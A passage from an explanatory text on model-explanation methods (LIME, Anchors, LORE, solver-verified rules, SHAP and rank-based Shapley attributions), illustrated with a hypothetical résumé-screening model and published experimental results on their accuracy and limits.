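Drawing copies this way has the same effect as LIME's closeness weights. If LIME uses all eight variants equally often and D² counts the changed inputs, each change multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. A width σ of about 0.67 then reproduces the row for p = 0.9. With a very large σ, LIME produces the row for p = 0.5, so its "local" explanation is the global weighted sum that the previous section fitted to all eight applicants.

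Each row is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, so none is a mistake. But an applicant who asks how many points the gap took off would hear 10 from one consultant and 18 from another, though both used the same method on the same model. The true figure for this person is 20, and the gap's weight approaches it as p approaches 1. Weights from a very tight neighbourhood can still mispredict the effect of two changes made together. Near p = 1, the weights are +40 for experience and −20 for the gap, so an applicant who used them to predict their score with the experience and no gap would get 40 + 40 + 20 = 100. The model gives 80, because experience already cancels the deduction for the gap.

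Analysts also have to choose whether to fit LIME to the score or to the decision. If f is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, then at p = 0.9 the weights are 0.91 for experience, −0.81 for the gap and 0.09 for the test. Passing the test hardly matters near this applicant, since failing it would have led to the same rejection. If the explanation could list only two inputs, LIME would keep experience and the test when fitted to the score, but experience and the gap when fitted to the decision.

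Real models can behave worse than this one. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network on two inputs, picked one case, and fitted a weighted formula inside circles of different sizes around it. The first input's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The formula also agreed with the network more often as the circle shrank, up to a point. They recommend looking at a range of sizes instead of trusting a preset one. That seems a sensible minimum check for an employer. If the sign of a factor changes with the size of the circle, the explanation isn't ready to send to an applicant.

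Random sampling also adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to it, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples reduces the noise but not the difference between −10 and −18.

### What LIME has been good for

To test whether LIME finds the right factors, Ribeiro and colleagues used models whose factors they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, and checked how many of those words LIME put in its list of ten. On average it found more than 90% of them, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction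 unchanged.

This is decent evidence that LIME can find the relevant words, but it covers only simple models, and a logistic regression is close to the weighted sum that LIME fits. The test also counted a word as found whatever weight LIME gave it, so it would not have detected the difference between −10 and −18. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

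The most persuasive examples in the LIME paper are about finding faults in models. One model sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages from outside the newsgroups, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data was less accurate on the original posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

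A résumé screener could go wrong in the same way by learning the standard footer that one recruitment agency adds to its candidates' files. An engineer can spot this fault as long as the footer appears in LIME's list. An applicant who wants to know how much an employment gap counted also needs the number to be accurate. That is harder to achieve, and it can depend on LIME's settings.

### Anchors: rules with an estimated precision

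A LIME explanation also does not state which other inputs it applies to. In *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), LIME's inventors give the example of a model that judges whether a sentence is positive. LIME's explanation for a sentence containing "not bad" gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly apply that weight to "not good". They propose instead an if-then rule called an *anchor*. In this example, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always predicts a positive sentiment. The rule does not apply if either word is missing.

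Two numbers describe an anchor. Write A for the rule and D for the distribution from which the software draws altered cases:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ matches } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P_{z \sim D}(z \text{ matches } A)$$

The software looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision passes a threshold, which the inventors set at 0.95. Using the example applicant and drawing all eight combinations equally often, the main candidates are:

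| Rule for "rejected" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Has a gap | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| No experience | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| No experience, passed the test | 0.50 | 1/4 |
| No experience, has a gap | 1.00 | 1/4 |

In its simplest form, the search starts with an empty rule and adds whichever fact raises precision most. Here the first fact added is "no experience", which gives a precision of 0.75. If the threshold is 0.7, the search stops there and the applicant's explanation leaves out the gap. If it is 0.95, the search continues and adds the gap to the rule.

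Real models have too many combinations to count, so the software estimates each rule's precision from samples. It uses most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and it keeps the ten best partial rules at each stage so that one poor early choice does not ruin the search. The guarantee is that the rule's precision, itself a probability, is at least the threshold with high confidence (95% in the published settings).

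That guarantee applies to the distribution D. For tabular data, the software takes whole rows from a data set and overwrites the facts named in the rule. Suppose only 4% of the people in an employer's data passed the test and have no gap. When the software sets everyone's experience to "none", the model rejects all but that 4%. The rule "no experience" then has a precision of 0.96, so the explanation omits the gap even at the stricter threshold.

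Overwriting does help show whether a model uses a protected trait. In one anchor, a model of reoffending predicted re-arrest for people who were male, Black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had not committed a property crime. Changing only the race in a row can affect the model's output only if the model takes race as an input. So, apart from sampling error, race should not improve the precision of an anchor for a model that never receives it. The regression on COMPAS scores in the previous section, by contrast, could link race to the scores even if the model never received it. The drawback of overwriting one fact at a time is that it can create people who don't exist, such as a woman recorded as a husband.

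In tests on income, reoffending and loan data with three kinds of model, Ribeiro and colleagues applied explanations of some cases to new ones. The anchors' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% when a simulated user applied LIME's weights to every new case, however far it was from the case explained. The anchors achieved this precision by covering few cases, with one anchor applying on average to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test set, depending on the data and the model. A well-chosen set of anchors can cover more. In *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier workshop version of the method, two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a set of hospital records, although Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the models behaved simply over much of that data.

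They also asked 26 students to predict what the models would do, and to answer "I don't know" if unsure. After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students made predictions for only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89% of cases, and about 68% of those were right. On the reoffending data, about 98% of predictions were right with either method, and on the income data LIME was slightly ahead after a second explanation. The clearer benefit of anchors may be that readers can tell when they don't apply.

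Anchors are least helpful for close decisions. In one case, the model estimated a 57% chance of a salary above $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, occupation and country, so it described the person more than the model. In hiring, this would affect applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, and they seem the most likely to ask for an explanation.

Continuous inputs cause a further difficulty. The software has to cut them into bands, and the Alan Turing Institute warns in its guide to the technique that this can create arbitrary thresholds. If the software put everyone with three to seven years' experience in one band, no rule that relied on that band could separate applicants who meet the example model's five-year cutoff from those who don't.

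### LORE: a small tree around one case

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, which fits a decision tree to the applicant's neighbourhood. LORE creates the neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. The search aims for neighbours as close to the applicant as possible, with balanced numbers receiving the same decision as the applicant and the opposite one. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of such methods, LORE measures closeness by combining the share of categorical inputs that differ with an ordinary distance for numerical inputs.

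Balancing the neighbours matters in screening because passes can be rare. If a tool passes one applicant in 25, random variations on a rejected applicant may nearly all be rejected too, and a tree fitted to them would reveal little about what gets anyone through. A balanced sample includes enough of both outcomes to compare them. However, its proportions are artificial, so a tree's agreement with the model on these neighbours doesn't indicate how well the two would agree on real applicants.

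LORE reads the explanation off the tree by following the applicant's path from the top to the bottom. It also reads off other paths that lead to the opposite decision. For the example applicant, take as neighbours the three people who differ in one input. Together with the applicant, they make two rejections and two interviews:

| Neighbour | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The applicant (T = 1, E = 0, G = 1) | Rejected |
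| Failed the test instead | Rejected |
| Has the experience | Interview |
| Has no gap | Interview |

A tree that splits on experience and then on the gap fits all four neighbours. It gives the correct rule, "no experience and a gap, so rejected", and two ways to get an interview, which are having the experience or having no gap. The second is true for this applicant but false in general, because the model rejects people with no experience and no gap if they failed the test. None of the four neighbours fits that description, so the tree can classify them all correctly without splitting on the test.

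*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which builds on LORE, proposes combining many such local rules into an explanation of the whole model. Anyone doing this would first need to correct rules like the one about the gap.

### Rules that a solver can prove

LIME, Anchors and LORE all work from samples, so there may always be a case that they missed. For some models, software can rule this out. A *sufficient rule* is a set of facts about a person that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. If v is the applicant's list of values and S is a subset of the inputs, S is sufficient when

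$$\text{for every possible input } x: \quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x) = f(v)$$

Researchers also call these *abductive explanations*. The full list of facts about a person is always sufficient, so the useful ones are those from which nothing more can go. The basic method starts with all the facts and tries to delete them one at a time. For the rejected applicant:

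1. Delete "passed the test". Could anyone with no experience and a gap get an interview? No, so the test can go.
2. Delete "no experience". Could anyone with a gap get an interview? Yes, an experienced person could, so experience has to stay.
3. Delete "has a gap". Could anyone with no experience get an interview? Yes, someone who passed the test and has no gap could, so the gap has to stay.

This leaves "no experience and a gap", the anchor with a precision of 1. Here, though, no threshold or sample could have changed the result.

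A decision can have more than one such rule. An applicant who passed the test, has the experience and has no gap gets an interview with 80 points. "Has the experience" is sufficient, and so is "passed the test and has no gap". If the software tries to delete the test first, it ends with the experience rule. If it tries to delete experience first, it ends with the other. Both rules are correct, and which one the applicant sees depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the inputs.

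With three inputs, a person can check each question against a table. For larger models, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, use a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. They translate a gradient-boosted model into such conditions. Each path through each tree becomes a statement of the form "if these answers hold, this tree contributes this many points", and further conditions add up the points. To test whether a fact can be deleted from a rule, they fix the remaining facts and use the solver to search for an input that gets a different decision. If there is none, the deleted fact was unnecessary. The translation uses the trees' own cut-offs, so it need not divide values into arbitrary bands.

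The method requires the complete model, because the solver needs every tree, threshold and leaf value, whereas LIME and Anchors can run on a vendor's scoring interface. A vendor or an auditor with the model file could run it, but an employer or a rejected applicant who sees only scores could not. Someone could fit a surrogate tree and run the solver on that, but the proof would then apply to the surrogate rather than the vendor's model.

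### Checking the heuristic rules against every input

A solver can also test explanations from other methods. A single call shows whether a rule has an exception and, if it does, returns one. The first example from Ignatiev and colleagues is a model that classifies animals. The Anchors explanation for why the model called a pit viper a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, according to the data. The toad in the same data set also has none of these, but the model calls it an amphibian.

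They then ran what they believed to be the first check of LIME and Anchors over the whole input space. They trained boosted-tree models on five data sets about income, loans and crime, with 50 trees per class, and explained every distinct case. They called an explanation *optimistic* if the facts it named did not guarantee the decision, and *pessimistic* if the facts guaranteed it but some were unnecessary. The rest were correct and included no unnecessary facts.

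| Data set | LIME: optimistic | Anchors: optimistic | LIME: correct, nothing to spare | Anchors: correct, nothing to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Credit (German) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

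On two of the five data sets, more than 99% of the anchors had at least one exception. Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five, although its inventors had designed it to be more precise.

These figures are less damning than they look. An anchor is only meant to have a precision of about 95%, but a single exception among millions of combinations is enough to count it as optimistic here. The high precision that its inventors measured and the failures in this table can therefore both be accurate. LIME doesn't guarantee that its top inputs determine a decision, and Ignatiev and colleagues had to set the number of inputs it listed, using the length of a rule that the solver had already found. Users should not read either kind of explanation as "these facts alone led to the result", although a rejection letter that lists two or three reasons encourages that reading.

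Correct rules were also longer. On the German credit data, which has 21 inputs, anchors contained 2.2 facts on average, while the solver's repaired rules averaged 9.0, or 6.3 when it searched for the shortest possible rule. On the loan data, where Anchors did well, the solver's rules averaged only 1.4 facts, probably because a very high or very low credit score could be enough to determine the model's decision. A short explanation is most likely to be correct when the model's behaviour around that applicant is simple.

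### Applicants who could not exist

A solver checks every combination of inputs, including a 19-year-old with ten years' experience. A developer could reasonably object that such an exception doesn't matter. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested this objection in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They searched each data set for if-then rules with no exceptions, such as "if a person is a husband, that person is married", and added those rules to the solver's conditions. The solver could then no longer use people who broke the rules as counterexamples.

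The experiment covered 62 versions of 24 data sets and three types of model. The percentages are the shares of explanations that the solver confirmed:

| Type of model | LIME: all inputs | LIME: plausible inputs | Anchors: all inputs | Anchors: plausible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists | 6.1% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Small neural networks | 8.2% | 47.9% | 6.6% | 70.1% |

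The objection was largely right about Anchors, whose apparent errors mostly disappeared once the impossible people were excluded. But over a quarter of its explanations still had a plausible exception, and LIME was wrong in about four cases out of ten even on the boosted trees, where it did best. SHAP, which the next section describes, scored above 90% on all three types of model. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues counted every input that pushed toward the decision, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained facts that the solver could remove.

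Excluding people who could not exist also shortened the solver's own rules. For boosted trees on the income data, the average length of the shortest rules fell from 5.0 facts to 2.8.

The danger is in treating people who are missing from the data as impossible. The hypothetical employer in the previous section gives the work test only to experienced applicants and people returning after a break, so everyone in the data who passed the test without experience has a gap. Software that mines the data for exceptionless rules would find this one and pass it to the solver. The solver would then prove that "no experience" is sufficient for a rejection, because the rule excludes the only people who could contradict this. The explanation would come with a proof but omit the gap.

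Yu and colleagues' partial remedy is to list the mined rules on which an explanation depends. A recruiter who saw the rule "people who pass the test without experience always have a gap" might recognise it as an accident of who took the test. When the researchers checked the mined rules on fresh data, the average rule was about 99% accurate. But they extracted an average of about 2,000 rules per data set, and together these could exclude far more than 1% of real people.

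### How large a model can a solver handle?

Finding a sufficient rule from which no condition can be removed is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the shortest such rule is harder still. In practice, the 2019 models were manageable. For four of the five data sets, repairing a faulty anchor took less than half a second on average. For German credit, it took 8 seconds, or 63 seconds when the solver had to find the shortest rule. In the 2022 experiments, the solver explained a boosted-tree decision in about 80 milliseconds, compared with 98 for LIME and 351 for Anchors.

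Those models were small. The boosted tree models in the 2022 study had 25 trees per class, each at most three questions deep, and the widest layer in the neural networks had 64 units. Ignatiev and colleagues expected the difficulty of the problem to limit the method to small and medium-sized models. A screening tool that scores a dozen fields from an application form may be within that range, but a neural network that reads whole résumés is a much larger problem.

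In their 2026 survey of the wider field, Vidal and Ferry still describe scale as an important challenge. They also warn against treating NP-hardness as proof that a problem can't be solved in practice, because better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They suggest that even where exact answers remain infeasible for the largest models, exact results on smaller ones can show how inaccurate the faster, approximate methods are.

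## Dividing a score among its inputs: Shapley values and SHAP

The rule "no experience and a gap, so rejected" is correct for the example applicant, but it doesn't show how many points each fact took off the score. A *feature attribution* gives every input a number. In the most popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), these numbers add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It has become the de facto standard for models that predict from tables of data, according to the study *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*.

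### Averaging over every order

Interactions between inputs make a score hard to divide. In the example model, a gap lowers the score by 20 points, but only for people without five years' experience, so it isn't obvious how much of the loss is due to the gap and how much to the missing experience. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem of dividing earnings among partners who earn more together than apart. His solution pays each partner the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the partners could join one at a time.

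For a model, the inputs take the place of the partners and the score takes the place of the earnings. Write F for the set of all inputs, and v(S) for the average score in some reference population after setting the inputs in S to the applicant's values. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

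The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average, over all these orders, of the change in the expected score when input i becomes known.

If all eight possible profiles are equally likely, the expected scores for the rejected applicant are:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
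| Nothing | 50 |
| Passed the test | 65 |
| No experience | 35 |
| Has a gap | 45 |
| Passed the test, no experience | 50 |
| Passed the test, has a gap | 60 |
| No experience, has a gap | 25 |
| All three | 40 |

There are six orders in which to learn three facts:

| Order | Test | Experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, experience, gap | +15 | −15 | −10 |
| Test, gap, experience | +15 | −20 | −5 |
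| Experience, test, gap | +15 | −15 | −10 |
| Experience, gap, test | +15 | −15 | −10 |
| Gap, test, experience | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| Gap, experience, test | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| **Average** | **+15** | **−17.5** | **−7.5** |

The three contributions and the mean score of 50 add up to the applicant's score: 50 + 15 − 17.5 − 7.5 = 40. The test contributes the same amount in every order because it doesn't interact with the other inputs. The gap lowers the expected score by 10 if the missing experience is already known, but by only 5 if it isn't, because half of all applicants have the experience and lose nothing for a gap.

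The formula deducts 20 from this applicant for the gap, but none of these figures is 20. The −7.5 is still correct, because it measures how far the gap moves this person from the average applicant and splits the interaction's effect between the two inputs that cause it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's exact output (*local accuracy*). An absent input gets zero (*missingness*). And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution can't fall (*consistency*). This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but the proof takes v as given, so the analyst still has to choose it.

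### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Three inputs need eight expected scores. Thirty inputs would need more than a billion, so practical tools take shortcuts.

KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a regression. It makes copies of the applicant that keep some inputs and replace the rest with values from the reference population, runs the copies through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, as LIME does. The difference from LIME is in how much each copy counts. If there are M inputs and a copy keeps k of them, its weight is

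$$w(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one input or nine counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. A copy that keeps none of the inputs (k = 0) or all of them (k = M) has infinite weight. This forces the fitted formula to match the population's average score exactly in the first case and the applicant's own score exactly in the second. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the Shapley values if it uses every possible set of inputs. In practice, tools use only a sample of the sets, so their results are estimates.

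SHAP's values can differ from those of an ordinary linear fit because they must add up to the model's exact score. The best linear formula for the example model gives this applicant 45 points: 50, plus 15 for the test, minus 15 for experience and minus 5 for the gap. SHAP must also account for the five-point difference between that result and the model's score, which it splits equally between experience and the gap.

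Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, but it requires many queries. TreeSHAP is faster but works only on models made of trees. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* describes it as exact, with a running time that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs, because it uses the trees' internal structure instead of sampling. This works because each path through a tree tests only a few inputs, and the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values. However, the analyst needs access to the model itself, not just its scores.

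A model that reads text may have thousands of inputs, too many to chart separately. Their attributions can be grouped, but only by adding them. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* summed the attributions of the many measurements within each of a patient's signals to get one figure per signal, and noted that averages would no longer add up to the prediction. A résumé tool could likewise sum the attributions of all the words about past employers, for example.

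### Compared with whom?

The reference population is called the *baseline*, and changing it can change how the score is divided. Suppose the employer recruits through a scheme for people returning to work, so everyone in the pool has a gap. The four possible profiles score 10, 50, 40 and 80, and the mean is 45. The same applicant's score of 40 is now 5 points below the mean, and this difference splits into +15 for the test, −20 for experience and 0 for the gap.

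The gap gets zero because everyone in the pool has one, so learning that this applicant has one changes nothing. Yet without the gap, the model would give the applicant 60 points and an interview. It would therefore be wrong to read the zero as meaning that the gap didn't matter.

A baseline can also be a single person, and then the attributions divide up the difference between two people:

| Baseline | Mean score | Test | Experience | Gap |
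|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles | 50 | +15 | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| Everyone has a gap | 45 | +15 | −20 | 0 |
| One person with the test, the experience and no gap | 80 | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| The applicant, but without the gap | 60 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values and adds up to 40. This affects how to read claims about SHAP's accuracy, because some evaluations measure an attribution's fidelity by checking whether its numbers add up to the model's output, and Shapley values pass that test by construction. By that measure, all four rows have perfect fidelity, including the one that assigns zero to the gap.

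SHAP can also make the opposite error and assign a nonzero value to an input that makes no difference to an applicant's score. An applicant who passed the test and has both the experience and a gap scores 80, and would still score 80 without the gap. With all eight profiles as the baseline, SHAP gives the gap a value of −2.5.

People do misread small values in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria for patients were unnecessary. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result. An employer deciding which hiring criteria to drop could easily make the same mistake.

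So a chart that shows −7.5 for "employment gap" is incomplete unless it also states the baseline. The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a rejected applicant, but choosing its baseline requires already knowing what the problem was.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

When the software replaces the inputs it treats as unknown, the replacements can either preserve or ignore correlations with the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee's definition preserves them, because v(S) is the average score among people who share the applicant's known values. That average is hard to estimate, so they also offer a simpler calculation that treats the inputs as independent. This calculation breaks correlations because it combines the applicant's known values with other people's values for the remaining inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP breaks correlations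 by default.

The choice matters most for proxies. Take the pool from the first section in which the people with a gap are exactly those who took parental leave, and suppose the data include leave as a fourth input, which the model ignores. The eight combinations of test, experience and gap are still equally likely. The applicant's score of 40 splits as follows:

| Method | Test | Experience | Gap | Parental leave |
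|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking correlations | +15 | −17.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Keeping correlations | +15 | −18.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

An engineer who wants to know which inputs the formula uses should break the correlations between them. Parental leave then correctly gets zero, because changing it never changes the score. But an equality officer could conclude from the same zero that parental leave is unrelated to the scores, even though everyone who took leave and lacks the experience loses 20 points.

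Keeping the correlations reveals that connection, because anyone who learns that an applicant took leave should expect a lower score. However, the chart makes leave look like an input to the model. It also gives the gap only half of the importance assigned to leave and the gap together, and adding more inputs that duplicate the gap would shrink its bar further. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers showing that this version of SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

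Neither version can assign part of the score to an input that isn't in the data. If the employer never recorded parental leave, it won't appear in any SHAP chart. Finding its effect requires comparing outcomes for people who did and didn't take leave, much as Gojob compared its model's predictions across groups.

Breaking correlations also lets the model's scores for people who could not exist influence the result, as happens with TREPAN's invented cases. Correlated inputs also make importance rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the top-ranked input was unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets.

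A different complaint applies to both versions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP gives importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. Suppose people are randomly given either an easy or a hard work test. The test's difficulty has nothing to do with how well they later do the job. But a good model will add points for the hard test to make the results comparable, so SHAP gives the difficulty credit. That credit correctly describes the model, which does use the difficulty.

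### The impossibility theorems

The reason SHAP goes wrong is easy to see in the pool where everyone has a gap. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that similar failures are possible for any applicant and almost any baseline if the model comes from a flexible enough family.

Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score in the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

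An invented example gives the idea. Two models score applicants on years of experience alone, with straight lines between the points shown:

| Years of experience | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 |

Half of the baseline pool has no experience and half has ten years, so the average score is 50 under either model. The applicant scores 60 under both, so experience gets +10 in each case. But another year of experience would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, and you can't tell from the +10 which model produced it.

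Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible in a rich family of models. Choose any behaviour near the applicant, such as rising, falling or flat, and any attribution, such as +10, −3 or zero. Some model in the family combines the two. They make two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes people whose values lie outside the range of changes in question. One such person is enough.
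- The family includes models that behave as chosen near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, say that the score rises with experience or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's decision rule by its worst performance over all the models that fit each hypothesis:

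$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to identify falling models at least 90% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to identify rising ones more than 10% of the time, so its guarantees are no better than those of a biased coin flip.

This result concerns guarantees and does not mean that SHAP gets the direction wrong half the time on a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for one simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the curve's actual direction between a quarter and half of the time.

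The researchers tested trained neural networks on eight standard data sets: five tables, about wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish, and three collections of images. They trained ten networks on each data set, picked 20 test cases, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but they also often failed, and no method did well on the images.

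These results make a SHAP chart a poor basis for advice to applicants, but they don't affect several other uses and models. For a weighted sum, SHAP gives each input its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Anyone who knows both values can recover the weight by dividing the SHAP value by that difference, unless the applicant is exactly average on that input, in which case SHAP gives it zero whatever its weight. The theorems also assume inputs that can take more than a few values, so they don't formally cover yes-or-no inputs like those in the example model. They don't seem to cover boosted trees either, because the scores of boosted trees move in steps, although a large enough set of trees can come very close to any bent line. The experiments used only neural networks, none of them trained on hiring data.

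The theorems also give no reason to doubt SHAP's arithmetic. The +10 correctly describes how the applicant compares with the pool, but it is not an estimate of what would happen if the applicant had another year.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose answering that question by querying the model directly. For the rejected applicant, this takes one query: changing the gap to "no gap" and running the model again gives 60. Questions about ranges of values take more queries. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. A computer can run a small screening model that many times quickly, but a vendor that limits queries to its interface could make this impractical.

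### When the outcome is a place in a ranking

Gojob's model ranks workers for job offers, and many employers similarly use scores to rank applicants and interview the top few. An applicant's rank depends on who else applied, but a breakdown of the applicant's score leaves out the other applicants.

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with eight college applicants. The formula gives 40% weight to school grades, 40% to an admissions test and 20% to an essay. Ranking the applicants by the essay alone produces the same top four in the same order, because the leading applicants' grades and test results are so similar that the essay separates them. The input with the smallest weight therefore has the most influence on who gets in. If one applicant, Dia, raised her essay mark from 4 to 5, her total would rise from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would only tie with the two applicants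 above her and would stay third.

Their software keeps Shapley's averaging but divides the applicant's rank among the inputs instead of the score. It replaces some of the applicant's inputs with other people's values and ranks the altered applicant against the real competitors. For an employer with k interview slots, it can also record whether the altered applicant makes the top k. To explain why one person ranked above another, it uses the other person's values as the baseline.

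The example applicant scored 40 and comes sixth among the eight profiles. If tied applicants share the better place, the average rank is 4, so there are two lost places to explain. Now suppose instead that the applicant's seven rivals all scored 80, and keep the eight profiles as the baseline for the inputs:

| What is being explained | Test | Experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +15 points | −17.5 points | −7.5 points |
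| Rank among the eight profiles | 0.9 places gained | 2.0 places lost | 1.0 place lost |
| Rank against seven rivals on 80 | 0.9 places gained | 2.6 places lost | 0 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. Against the strong rivals, the gap makes no difference because the applicant would rank last with either 40 or 60 points. An explanation of the score would still present the gap as having hurt the applicant.

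Explanations of a score and of a rank can also differ in real data. Pliatsika and colleagues analysed a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M came 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, and theory counted against it. In the explanation of its rank, systems research contributed most and all four areas helped. The department's hiring committee would draw different conclusions from the two explanations about which area to hire in.

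Their example closest to personnel decisions is a benchmark in which a moving company ranks applicants by sex, race and weight-lifting ability. They trained two ranking models on it and explained the positions of 100 people in each test set of 2,000. In one model, sex had no apparent effect, but race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places. In the other, sex and race largely determined the ranking, and lifting ability had little effect in several parts of the list. Both models still relied on race after training on a version of the data meant to remove bias. This is a good use of attributions, since they would have shown an auditor that the correction had failed. It was also an easy case, because the models received race and sex as inputs and the software could vary them. For a commercial tool that receives only names, schools and career gaps, there would be no attribution for either.

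Explanations of rank take longer to compute. On income data with ten inputs, an exact explanation took over half an hour per person. Using samples of 20 other people and storing repeated results cut this to under ten seconds, and the attributions still added up to almost exactly the right rank. In a small test, seven people who saw explanations of rank answered 73% of questions about the department ranking correctly, compared with 67% for six who saw explanations of the score. With only 13 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

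### SHAP on hiring and turnover data

Most published uses of SHAP in personnel work concern turnover or job matching. According to *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, earlier turnover studies often show only a bar chart of each input's average importance across the workforce and report that the ranking fits managers' intuition.

Such charts usually average the size of the SHAP values and ignore their signs. For the example model, with all eight profiles equally likely, the bars would be 15 for the test, 15 for experience and 5 for the gap. The gap looks minor, and the chart doesn't show that it can keep an inexperienced applicant from getting an interview but has no effect on an experienced one. Gojob's published averages for its 14 features have the same limitation.

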